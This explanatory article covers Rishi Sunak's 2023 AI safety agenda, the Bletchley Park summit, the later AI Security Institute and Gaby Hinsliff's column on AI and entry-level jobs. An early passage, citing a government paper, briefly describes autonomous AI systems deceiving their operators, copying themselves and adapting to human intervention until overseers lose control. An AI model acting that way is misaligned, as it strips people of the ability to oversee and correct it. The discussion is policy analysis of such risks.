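# Gaby Hinsliff on Rishi Sunak's AI safety agenda and the Bletchley Park summit

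## Sunak's turn to AI safety in 2023

Gaby Hinsliff is a political journalist and Guardian columnist, according to her author page at Prospect, a British magazine for which she also writes. Her only known column on Rishi Sunak's AI safety agenda dates from May 2023, before he had announced a summit.

Sunak, the Conservative prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, built his AI safety agenda in about seven months. In March 2023 his government's plan for AI was a set of principles for existing regulators to apply. In November he hosted ministers, officials and company heads from around the world at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, to discuss whether the most advanced AI might escape human control.

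The government used "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose AI models. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives the fullest official definition. It applies the term to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day, and to some narrower systems that could cause harm. The definition is relative, with no fixed threshold of computing power or skill.

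Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explains that as AI systems become more autonomous and goal-directed, they might deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt to human attempts to intervene, until the people overseeing them could no longer constrain them. Present harms are those caused by AI already in use, such as lost jobs, bias, fraud and disinformation.

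### From light-touch rules to a safety taskforce

On 29 March 2023 Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented to Parliament the UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. White papers are formal policy statements that often precede a bill, but ministers did not intend to legislate at first. They set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people could challenge an AI system's decision and get a remedy. Existing regulators would apply these in their own sectors, and there would be no new AI regulator.

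Ministers expected to place regulators under a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles when parliamentary time allowed, but would drop this plan if the non-statutory version proved effective. They argued that early legislation would burden businesses and slow the state's response as the technology changed. They also preferred to regulate uses rather than the technology itself, since a chatbot poses different risks when summarising an article than when giving medical advice.

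Within a month, on 24 April, Sunak and Donelan announced £100m for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained on very large amounts of data and can perform many different tasks. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the new body would be modelled on the Covid-19 vaccine taskforce and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Its purposes at this point were mostly economic. It would spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and public-service procurement, build "sovereign" British capability and encourage adoption across the economy, with the first public-service pilots due within six months. Donelan said the taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability, but her stated reason was that businesses and the public needed to trust the technology before they would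 adopt it.

On 24 May Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three companies his government regarded as the most advanced in the field. In their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they reported discussing risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". This was the first time No 10 had acknowledged an existential risk from AI. But the statement only listed the risk among the topics discussed, with no estimate of its likelihood and no new policy, and otherwise reaffirmed the approach of the white paper.

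Six days later the same three chief executives signed a much blunter statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's leading prize, for work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, who shared the award and led AI research at Meta, had not signed.

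Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, while visiting Washington for talks with President Biden. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cited the experts' warning from the previous week and said the meeting would agree measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks. It also made a commercial case, saying that Britain's AI sector employed 50,000 people and that leaving the EU allowed the country to act faster.

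Five days later, in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak told technology companies that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation". He announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised early or priority access to their models for safety research. He also said that the taskforce's £100m was more than any other government was dedicating to AI safety. Ministers had announced the same £100m seven weeks earlier, chiefly for infrastructure, procurement and adoption, so the comparison depends on counting all of it as safety money.

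The taskforce then moved towards that description. On 18 June ministers named its chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on the state of AI. Safety research ahead of the summit would be "a key focus", according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, and Hogarth agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that build foundation models. On 7 September ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce to reflect its role in evaluating risks to public safety and global security. They told MPs about the change on 19 September in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), where they also listed an advisory board that included Bengio, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI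 systems act as humans intend. The taskforce also kept its earlier job of developing uses of AI for the public sector.

### The Royal Society speech

Sunak made his fullest case on 26 October at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. That morning the government had taken what he called the "highly unusual step" of publishing its own analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he warned that AI could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build. He said terrorists could use it to spread fear and destruction, and criminals could use it for cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud or child sexual abuse. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely, through the kind of system that some people call superintelligence.

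He was careful about the last of these risks. He quoted the extinction statement from May, but told the public not to lose sleep over the risk and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders still had a responsibility to take it seriously, even if it was unlikely, because the consequences would be very severe and many of the biggest developers were warning of it themselves.

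"The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," Sunak said, and he gave two reasons. He believed in a presumption in favour of innovation, which he called a point of principle, and he asked how the state could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He therefore treated uncertainty as a reason both to act and to hold off legislating. Those positions are consistent only if the state uses the delay to learn, and he gave that job to a new AI Safety Institute, which would examine and test new types of model for everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. He said that only the companies making AI were then testing it for safety, and that they should not be "marking their own homework".

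Sunak also defended his invitation to China, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. He proposed an international panel of experts to report on the science of AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Much of the rest was about AI's opportunities. He promised almost £1bn for a supercomputer, £2.5bn for quantum computers and a further £100m for using AI to find treatments for previously incurable diseases.

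### The summit at Bletchley Park

About 150 people attended the summit on 1 and 2 November, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They included the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, the European Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and representatives of China's science ministry. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also attended, and Musk was due to stream a conversation with Sunak after the close. President Biden, the French president and the German chancellor did not attend, as the law firm Taylor Wessing noted in *The AI Safety Summit*. The civil society groups and research bodies on the UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), ranged from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League to the Centre for AI Safety, though the balance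 of the guest list was disputed.

On the first day of the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or failures of control, and said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also affirmed an urgent need to address fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content in AI more broadly.

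The signatories' commitments were weaker than their description of the risks. They agreed to cooperate in identifying and understanding frontier risks and to act on them "as appropriate", to support an international network of safety research, and to meet again in 2024. They also agreed to develop risk-based policies in their own countries, while accepting that these might differ with national circumstances and law. They wrote that developers of frontier models had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged companies to be open about their plans for managing harmful capabilities, but imposed no requirements on them.

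The countries also backed a "State of the Science" report chaired by Bengio, the closest equivalent to the expert panel Sunak had proposed in his speech. The report would summarise existing research on frontier AI and make no policy recommendations.

The agreement on testing came on the second day and had fewer participants. Ten countries and the EU took part, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. China did not take part. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak called it a "landmark agreement" between "like-minded governments" and companies to work together on testing new models before release. A week later, in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the technology minister, Paul Scully, told Parliament of a joint agreement that frontier models would be tested for safety before and after release.

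The text itself, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is more guarded. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks, and acknowledged that testing should happen before and after deployment. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in their own capacity to test, and plan to share results where they can do so safely. In the chair's summary, the UK government added a more direct promise from the companies to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. Neither document sets a deadline for companies to hand over a model or specifies what would follow from a bad result.

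None of these commitments was legally binding. The Declaration is a political statement, not a treaty, and the testing plan relied on the companies' consent.

Britain's firmest step, and one it could take alone, was to turn the Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, still led by Hogarth. The UK government announced the change in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, along with agreements to work with a counterpart institute in the United States and with the government of Singapore. The institute took over the taskforce's research and evaluations, while the technology department kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and building British capability, as Markson reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023). This ended the taskforce's original mixture of aims. But the institute had no regulatory powers. It would not certify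 any system as safe, the UK government wrote in the institute's founding paper, and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Sharing information with it would be voluntary.

Several participants at the summit suggested that voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing in due course, and some raised the idea of requiring developers to prove certain models safe before deploying them. The chair left both for later meetings. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Sunak said on the closing day that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary but that this was the time to move quickly without them, according to Newswav's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms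 to vet AI models* (2023).

### The reasons Sunak gave

Sunak's main stated reason was public safety, which he presented as a duty of the state. He said at the Royal Society that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and that only nation states had "the power and legitimacy" to keep their people safe. Companies racing to build the best models had incentives that conflicted with that goal.

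He was just as open about the economic motive. At London Tech Week he introduced AI as part of growth, one of his five priorities for government, and said that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". In October he argued that "the future of AI is safe AI", and that a country known for safety would therefore attract the jobs and investment. In his argument safety and growth were a single policy, which helps to explain why he could spend £100m on a taskforce and decline to legislate in the same speech.

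Sunak also spoke about leadership and how it would be remembered. At the Royal Society he contrasted "the right thing" with "the easy thing" and asked voters to trust him with long-term decisions. He closed the summit by speaking of an "extraordinary legacy of hope and opportunity" for future generations. In June he had described a letter he found in a British Library collection, in which Charles Babbage thanked the chancellor of the 1830s for funding his difference engine, a forerunner of the computer. Sunak said he was determined that researchers visiting the library in 200 years would find that his government had shown the same courage and vision.

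## What Hinsliff wrote about AI and government

Hinsliff's column, *If bosses fail to check AI's onward march, their own jobs will soon be written out of the script*, appeared in the Guardian in early May 2023, about a month before Sunak announced the summit. She wrote about who should decide whether AI takes over a person's job, and whether government should have a say in that decision.

### The writers' strike and junior jobs

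She began with Hollywood, where the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, had gone on strike on 2 May. The writers had long-standing complaints about pay, partly because streaming services order shorter series, but AI was also one of the main reasons for the strike (Coyle, 2023, *A.I. is one of the main reasons that Hollywood writers are on strike*). The union wanted studios to agree that AI would not write or rewrite scripts or supply source material for them, and that nobody would train AI on its members' work. The studios offered an annual consultation on the technology.

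Hinsliff sided with the writers on the quality of the work. She wrote that AI produced "hollow pastiche rather than art" because it learned by scanning what people had already written. Thomas (2023) quoted that passage in *Writers will lose to AI*, a reply in the Spectator magazine, and objected that human writers learn the same way, as James Joyce did by reading a great many books before he wrote *Ulysses*. Thomas also argued that writers who believe machine prose will never be any good have little reason to demand a ban on it.

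The second objection is weaker than it looks, because Hinsliff's argument about employment doesn't depend on her view of art. A studio can replace a writer with something worse if it is cheap enough and audiences put up with it. The headline of Coyle's report includes the complaint that people were using AI "to create mediocrity". And if Thomas is right that AI will eventually write better than people, the threat to writers' jobs is even greater.

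Hinsliff extended the worry from screenwriters to people at the start of their careers, citing a hiring freeze at IBM as one example. Unlike a round of redundancies, a freeze takes nobody's job, so there is no one to go on strike. It harms applicants, who never get an interview. It may also harm the employer later, since junior staff usually learn a trade by doing its simpler tasks, which are often the first a company can automate.

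### The poll and the Onward report

As evidence that the public wanted action, Hinsliff cited a poll in which 63% of respondents favoured government intervention. The research firm FocalData surveyed 1,000 people between 27 and 29 April for Jimmy's Jobs of the Future, a podcast presented by the former No 10 adviser Jimmy McLoughlin. According to HuffPost UK's *Majority Of Brits Think Government Must Intervene To Stop AI Taking Their Jobs*, the 63% thought the government should intervene "to stop jobs being destroyed", and 60% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs overall.

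The margin of error for a sample of that size is about three percentage points, so the majority is secure, but what it means is less certain. The phrase about jobs being destroyed is easy to agree with, and it mentions no policy or cost. Of the respondents, 52% had never used ChatGPT and only 16% had used it at work. McLoughlin wrote in *Why training could put our AI fears to bed* that how intervention would work in practice would be "one of the biggest public policy questions of our time". He made the mild suggestion that the state might encourage employers to provide training, which two-thirds of respondents wanted and fewer than one in five had received that year.

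A separate survey supports the general pessimism but gives less support to the personal fear. YouGov's *Six in ten expect more jobs will be lost to robotics and AI* followed reports that BT, the telecoms company, would cut up to 55,000 jobs, as many as a fifth of them because of AI and other technology. It found that 64% of Britons expected a net loss of jobs and 7% a net gain. Yet 59% of workers thought that people would still mainly be doing jobs like theirs in 30 years' time, which suggests that many of them expected AI to take other people's jobs.

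Hinsliff's other main source was *The Generative AI Revolution* (Merali and Merali, 2023), a report published on 3 May by the centre-right think tank Onward. One of its two authors, Shabbir Merali, had been a special adviser in Downing Street. Merali and Merali conceded that earlier fears of mass unemployment had often been unfounded but wrote that "this time the warnings should be heeded". They reasoned that older machines had taken over routine tasks, whereas the new systems could do cognitive and creative ones. They thought AI could automate the work of paralegals and graphic designers "partly or wholly out of existence". They also described a successful corporate lawyer with "effectively unlimited interns at her fingertips", who becomes far more productive and no longer needs human interns. This example is close to Hinsliff's concern about entry-level work.

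The Meralis recommended that the Treasury prepare to shift some of the tax burden from labour to capital in the medium term. They also wanted better forecasting of the skills employers would need, more retraining, and more high-level qualifications in science and technology. Hinsliff cited their report but did not adopt any of these measures as her own.

### "God-like intelligence" and the jobs already changing

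She was most critical of politicians, complaining that they were debating "God-like intelligence" while saying far less about AI that was already disrupting people's jobs. Ian Hogarth, who later became the taskforce's chair, had used the same adjective in April in a Financial Times essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI".

This is the passage that bears most directly on Sunak's agenda, but Hinsliff wrote it in early May, when his government's published AI policy consisted mainly of the white paper and a taskforce with mostly economic aims. Neither put superintelligence first. She was describing a wider political conversation, and her criticism fits the programme Sunak built over the next six months better than the one he had when she wrote. She could not have meant the line as a comment on the Bletchley Park summit, although a reader who knows about the summit could easily take it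 as one.

Hinsliff's complaint was that politicians gave too much attention to a possible future danger relative to a change already under way. She did not argue that the extreme risks were imaginary, and her complaint would stand even if they were real, so evidence that frontier AI might escape human control does not answer it. Evidence that ministers were also working on jobs would answer it, and Sunak did later raise jobs with Elon Musk in their conversation after the summit, as the London Review of Books' *Llamas, Pizzas, Mandolins* recounted.

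The Onward report is also evidence against treating the two concerns as rivals. The Meralis cited a survey of AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of AI posing an existential risk at 5%. They wanted Britain to make leading international efforts on AI safety one of its "highest foreign policy objectives", and they called for a national framework for evaluating AI systems and a single regulator, the Office for Foundational Models. They proposed the tax shift and the retraining in the same report. Sunak later pursued the international leadership and the evaluations, but he created no new regulator, and his main AI announcements that year included no equivalent of the tax shift.

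### The employer's dilemma

Hinsliff argued that choices about replacing people with AI could not be left to the market or to chief executives. She gave the example of an employer who might prefer to keep staff but may have to replace them because rivals will. The table below illustrates this with invented annual profits in millions of pounds, listing the firm's profit first and its rival's second.

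| | Rival keeps its staff | Rival replaces its staff |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps its staff** | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| **Firm replaces its staff** | 13, 5 | 7, 7 |

If the rival keeps its staff, the firm earns 13 by replacing its own and 10 by keeping them. If the rival replaces its staff, the firm earns 7 by doing the same and 5 by keeping them. The firm earns more by replacing its staff in both cases, and the rival faces the same choice, so both replace their staff and each earns 7. Each would have earned 10 if both had kept their staff, because once both have cut their costs, they compete by lowering prices and lose the savings. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

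On these figures, Hinsliff's claim is sound. A well-meaning chief executive who keeps the staff loses half the firm's profit and doesn't save the jobs at the rival firm. Appeals to conscience won't change the outcome, so something has to bind both firms at once.

But the result depends on the bottom right-hand cell, where both firms replace their staff. If each earned 11 there, replacement would still be the better choice in every case, but it would leave the employers better off. Customers might also gain from lower prices, and only the staff would lose. Employers would then face no dilemma and have no reason to welcome a common rule, so the case for intervention would have to rest on whether the workers' losses outweigh everyone else's gains. The warning in Hinsliff's headline that bosses' own jobs will go too suggests the first version, though editors usually write newspaper headlines.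 Her example doesn't establish which version is closer to the truth, and the answer probably varies by industry.

It also leaves open what government should do. A charge of more than £3m on any firm that replaced its staff would make keeping them the better choice in both columns. The Meralis' tax shift would also encourage firms to keep staff, by making people cheaper to employ relative to machines, but they proposed only that the Treasury prepare for it. The kind of training McLoughlin suggested would help people who lose their jobs find others, but would do little to change the employer's incentives. Public support for a specific measure may also be weaker than the 63% suggests. In a later YouGov survey, *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK*, 47% supported a tax on AI and 20% opposed it.

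Thomas argued that no sane studio could accept the writers' demands, because foreign studios would go on using AI and "steal a huge advantage over Hollywood". This difficulty applies to all national measures. His reasoning is the same as in Hinsliff's example, but with countries in place of firms. In the table, a British firm that faced the charge would keep its staff and earn 5, while a foreign rival that did not face it would earn 13. Thomas concluded that the writers would lose. Someone who accepts Hinsliff's premise could conclude instead that the rule has to cover more countries, or that it will work best in trades with little foreign competition.

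The strike ended better for the writers than Thomas expected. After 148 days and with more than 11,000 writers affected, the union won provisions on the use of AI in script development, the first such protections in any creative industry's collective agreement, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI and Screenwriting*. The studios had conceded much more than an annual consultation. This supports Hinsliff's view that a shared rule can hold back competitive pressure, but the rule came from a contract between a union and employers, not from a new law. It also depended on the bargaining power writers have because screenwriting in America is practically a closed shop, and graduates applying for a first office job have nothing comparable.

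### Entry-level jobs three years later

The evidence available by late 2026 on her worry about junior staff was mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), found that in the American jobs most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find that AI was displacing workers in general. The Banque de France reached a similar result in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). Permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

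That is roughly what one would expect if companies were following IBM's example by keeping existing staff and hiring fewer beginners, but it doesn't prove that AI was the cause. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when interest rates were rising and many technology companies were starting to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Those pressures could also have affected new recruits most. The Work Foundation, a research body at Lancaster University, called the wider evidence on whether AI was driving unemployment "inconclusive" in the university's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*.

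Employers themselves were more willing to name AI as the reason. In King's College London's May 2026 survey, *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, 22% of employers said that AI had led them to cut jobs or take on fewer people, and the figure for large organisations was 29%. Some may have found AI a more flattering explanation than weak sales. In the same survey, 64% of employers said that investors, shareholders or senior leaders were encouraging them to use AI, and fewer than one in ten said these people were discouraging it. Managers are therefore under pressure, as in Hinsliff's example, although it may come from above as much as from rivals.

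IBM later changed course and announced plans to increase entry-level hiring substantially. Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Wiping Out Entry-Level Jobs* placed it among several employers that seemed to recognise the danger of cutting off their supply of future talent. The announcement does not show that the jobs were filled, but it points to a cost that the simple table omits. A company that stops hiring beginners will run short of experienced people some years later. If managers take that loss seriously, replacing junior staff may no longer be the better choice, even when rivals do it.

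On this evidence, Hinsliff was right to single out people starting their careers. Their prospects worsened in the exposed occupations in both the American and the French data, but neither study confirms the broader job losses that most respondents to her poll expected.

### The rest of the record

Searches by byline for June 2023 to mid-2024 found no other articles by Hinsliff on Sunak and AI, the summit, the AI Safety Institute or Musk's appearance with the prime minister. The searches did not cover the Guardian's own archive, so she may have written about any of these subjects. Prospect lists nine of her articles, and none has a title about AI. The Guardian's unsigned editorials and its other columnists' articles are not evidence of her views.

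She returned to AI in 2026, under a different government. An online directory of journalists summarises two Guardian pieces she wrote that summer, both about children. In June she interviewed Beeban Kidron, a film director turned campaigner, who called for technology companies to be regulated as toughly as tobacco and criticised successive British governments for failing to confront them. That criticism would cover Sunak's government, but it is Kidron's, and it concerns children's safety online. In July Hinsliff wrote about Meta's smartglasses, which can film children covertly, and about AI tools that can turn stolen photographs into abusive images. She was again writing about present harms, but this time she considered specific forms of regulation. According to the directory, she discussed stronger privacy laws, liability for manufacturers and a requirement for approval before such products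 go on sale, and argued that safety depended on companies designing out the risks they could foresee.

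## Serious policy or political positioning

By the time of the Bletchley Park summit, some commentators saw Sunak's interest in AI as an early response to a serious problem. Others thought that he was unpopular, expected to lose the next election, and was looking after his reputation and job prospects. Several thought both explanations were partly true.

### The case for serious policy

Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, published his first assessment, *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (Gill, 2023), on the day of Sunak's Royal Society speech. He allowed that Sunak might see AI as "his best chance at a lasting legacy" and a welcome distraction from problems at home, but thought he should also "be taken at his word", particularly since the summit was unlikely to win many votes. Gill also approved of Sunak's plan to establish the facts before choosing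 a solution, and to seek international agreement on a technology that crosses borders. He wrote that Covid had shown why governments should attend to unlikely risks with severe consequences.

The point about votes counts against an electoral motive, but less so against a wish for a legacy or a career, since neither depends on winning an election.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day of the summit and was more enthusiastic. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he argued that the internet's designers had not planned for people who would use it to do harm, and that nobody had held a meeting like Bletchley at that stage. The public, he wrote, still suffered cyber-attacks as a result. He conceded that the agreements were thin on detail and that "conference" would have been a better word than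 "summit". But Britain had not competed with other countries to host it, so he believed the alternative was no meeting at all. He also thought that a series of summits would give officials and companies deadlines to work to.

Michael Frank reached a similar verdict in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He called the summit "a substantive contribution to the development of global AI governance". Nine of the countries present, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, belonged to none of the main existing forums on AI, such as the G7 and the OECD. That supports the government's claim that it was adding to talks already under way.

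### The case for positioning

The bluntest statement of the opposite view appeared a week before the summit in the New European, a magazine since renamed the New World. *Here's why Rishi Sunak is REALLY talking about the dangers of AI* compared Sunak to a rich executive who senses redundancy coming and rewrites his LinkedIn page. It claimed that he was building up "Brand Rishi" and that, after losing the election, he would sit in a glass office in Silicon Valley, talking about AI. Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister, had set a precedent by becoming a senior executive at Meta.

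Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, made a more restrained criticism that did not rely on Sunak's career. He told PoliticsHome, in *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"*, that the government might be "more interested in being seen to be involved" than in asking the questions that mattered to people. He thought a government interested in serious policymaking would have invited different guests, but acknowledged that ministers had listened to some early complaints about the narrow range of interests represented.

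The timetable gives this reading some support. Gill noted that Sunak had rushed to call an international summit before Britain had settled its own regulatory position, and that he might have hurried because he wanted a legacy. Fear of fast-moving technology could explain the rush equally well.

After the summit, Gill combined the two readings. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (Gill, 2023), he saw "a PM with one eye on his legacy – and perhaps another on his future". He also judged that the testing agreement, permanent institute, scientific report and promise of further summits were close to the best outcome anyone could have expected two weeks earlier. Gill's combined reading is the most plausible of the three views. Sunak spoke openly about how future generations would remember him, and a prime minister who wants a good legacy has a reason to build something that works.

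### The Musk conversation at Lancaster House

On the evening of 2 November, shortly after closing the summit, Sunak interviewed Elon Musk on stage at Lancaster House, a government mansion in London. Musk ran Tesla, owned the social network X and had announced his AI company, xAI, that July. Sunak had advertised the event with a video in which the number on the door of 10 Downing Street turned into X's logo.

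X had exclusive broadcast rights, and other channels had to take their footage from it. Journalists sat in the back rows on one side and could not ask questions, according to an eyewitness account in the New Statesman. Sunak took off his jacket and opened with a compliment to Musk from Bill Gates.

Hours earlier, Musk had posted a cartoon mocking politicians who claimed to take AI risks seriously. On stage he was friendly and told Sunak that the summit would "go down in history as being very important" (Henshall, 2023, *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*).

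When Sunak asked about employment, Musk predicted that "there will come a point where no job is needed". He said AI would be able to do everything, and people would work only for the satisfaction. He promised a "universal high income" rather than a basic one. Sunak, uncomfortable with this, replied that he was "someone who believes work gives you meaning".

Gill wrote that Sunak had let Musk's claims about optional work go unchallenged. That is a little harsh, because Sunak did question whether a life without work would be a good one, though he did not contest Musk's forecast. The exchange also did not cover the more immediate problem in Hinsliff's column, in which AI removes some people's jobs while everyone still needs a wage.

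Musk said he disagreed with less than 1% of regulations. The New Statesman's reporter recalled that, less than a month earlier, Musk had complained that regulations were slowly strangling civilisation. Musk also called China's presence at the summit "essential", which helped Sunak, who said many people had criticised him for the invitation. Musk recommended physical off switches for robots. More convincingly, he said of open-source AI that people can read the code of ordinary software, but an AI model remains a black box even when its developer publishes it.

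Several people who admired the summit disliked this ending. Martin called the decision to hold the interview "silly". Gill found the conversation "oddly deferential" and asked whether No 10 had needed to give Musk so much control over the framing. A prime minister who sought a businessman's approval for his foreign policy, on that businessman's own platform, might seem to devalue the office. In *Sunak's toadying interview with Elon Musk has damaged what remains of his reputation*, The New European praised the summit's guest list and agreements but complained that Sunak had spoiled a rare success. Sunak had also said a week earlier that AI companies should not mark their own homework, yet he was now giving the owner of one an easy interview.

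In a BBC interview on the first day of the summit, Sunak defended engaging with Musk, saying that Musk had invested in AI, developed it and warned about it for more than a decade. Some MPs in both main parties agreed that the government had to engage with him. A Labour shadow minister told PoliticsHome that "you can't not engage with him", but called a question-and-answer session that promoted Sunak for a job on the American west coast "sycophantic and desperate".

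The New Statesman's reporter suspected that Sunak was more concerned with the job he already had, and wanted Musk's help in reaching "anti-woke" Conservative voters. The New European's simpler explanation was that Sunak was a fan of Musk. It rejected a theory it had published a week earlier, that Sunak was looking for work. It argued that Musk was too erratic to return a favour and too contentious for another company to want one of his admirers.

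### The institute's record

The institute Sunak founded survived his defeat in July 2024 and two changes of prime minister. By May 2026 it had about 100 staff and £360m of government funding, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. Its American counterpart was to receive about $10m that year, though the two sums may not cover the same period.

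The AI Security Institute had real access to models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in the world's computer networks. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. Its staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested. They pass such results to the companies, which try to fix the faults. The institute also published an overview of its first two years of testing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

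But the institute still had no regulatory power, and companies did not tell it how they trained their models. Eastern Eye reported that in July 2026 the institute gave models unrestricted internet access during tests, and later acknowledged that it should have supervised them more closely.

The weakness of voluntary access became clear that September. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model before release, although it gave comparable American organisations access. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release the previous week, according to a Press Association report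 published by AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that British officials feared frontier models would be reviewed only in Washington. A White House executive order had already provided for the US government to preview certain models, on a voluntary basis, before any other trusted partner, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. In October ministers said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government.

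In October 2023 Gill proposed judging Sunak's gamble by whether, three years later, Britain was at the forefront of an international network that set the global agenda on AI. By 2026 Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and others had similar institutes, and Australian officials had consulted the British one before opening theirs. Britain had helped to create the network, but it did not control the agenda, or even its own supply of models to test.

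### Existential risk and present harms

On the eve of the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, sent Sunak an open letter. They argued that he had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that the summit focused on speculative dangers at the expense of harms people were already suffering. Kamala Harris made a similar argument more diplomatically in London on the summit's first day. According to CSIS, she asked whether a faulty algorithm that threw an elderly man off his healthcare plan was not "existential for him".

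The critics' case against the guest list was fair but not overwhelming. The government's list named 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 from the technology industry. But the 46 included universities and research bodies, and most of the campaign groups in London that week met separately at the British Library because they had not been invited.

It is harder to establish whether work on existential risk displaced other work. Martin gave the best reason to think it could. He wrote that a decade or two earlier, governments worried in good faith about a "Cyber 9/11" had diverted effort to a threat that barely existed and neglected the ordinary software flaws behind data theft and daily disruption. He also regarded AI's dangers as largely separate problems, so work on keeping military AI under human control would not help someone who had lost their job.

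The institute's later priorities partly fit that worry. By May 2026 its main subjects were cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. They did not include bias, which Sunak had promised the institute would test for, or jobs.

Even so, frontier safety displaced industrial policy rather than worker protection, because its money came from a taskforce with mostly economic aims. Another explanation for the neglect of jobs is that the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, doubted that AI would cause job losses. Asked about them in April 2023, he said, "I just don't buy that." He was therefore unlikely to spend money on the problem, whatever the prime minister said about superintelligence.

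Hinsliff's May 2023 argument that politicians were neglecting the jobs AI was already changing is part of this dispute. The open letter made much the same complaint about the summit six months later. Her column does not settle the other disputes, because she wrote it before the institute existed and did not discuss a law on frontier models or explain Sunak's motives.

Sunak later conceded part of the point. In a 2026 interview with The House, Parliament's magazine, he said he wished he had "spoken to the country more about the change that is coming" and reassured people more. Elliott, in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, found him less confident than before that new jobs would replace the old ones in time, because AI was spreading so fast across so many occupations. Sunak now suggested that governments could rebalance the tax system to favour labour, an idea the Onward report had raised in 2023.

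He said that a prime minister can drive only "a handful of personal priorities" through the system and that AI should be one of the top three, though he did not say that existential risk had distracted him. If a prime minister's attention is that limited, the choice of what to emphasise about AI matters a good deal, as the critics had been saying. That choice was no easier by October 2026, when Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described British legislators as caught between preventing future catastrophe and addressing present harm.

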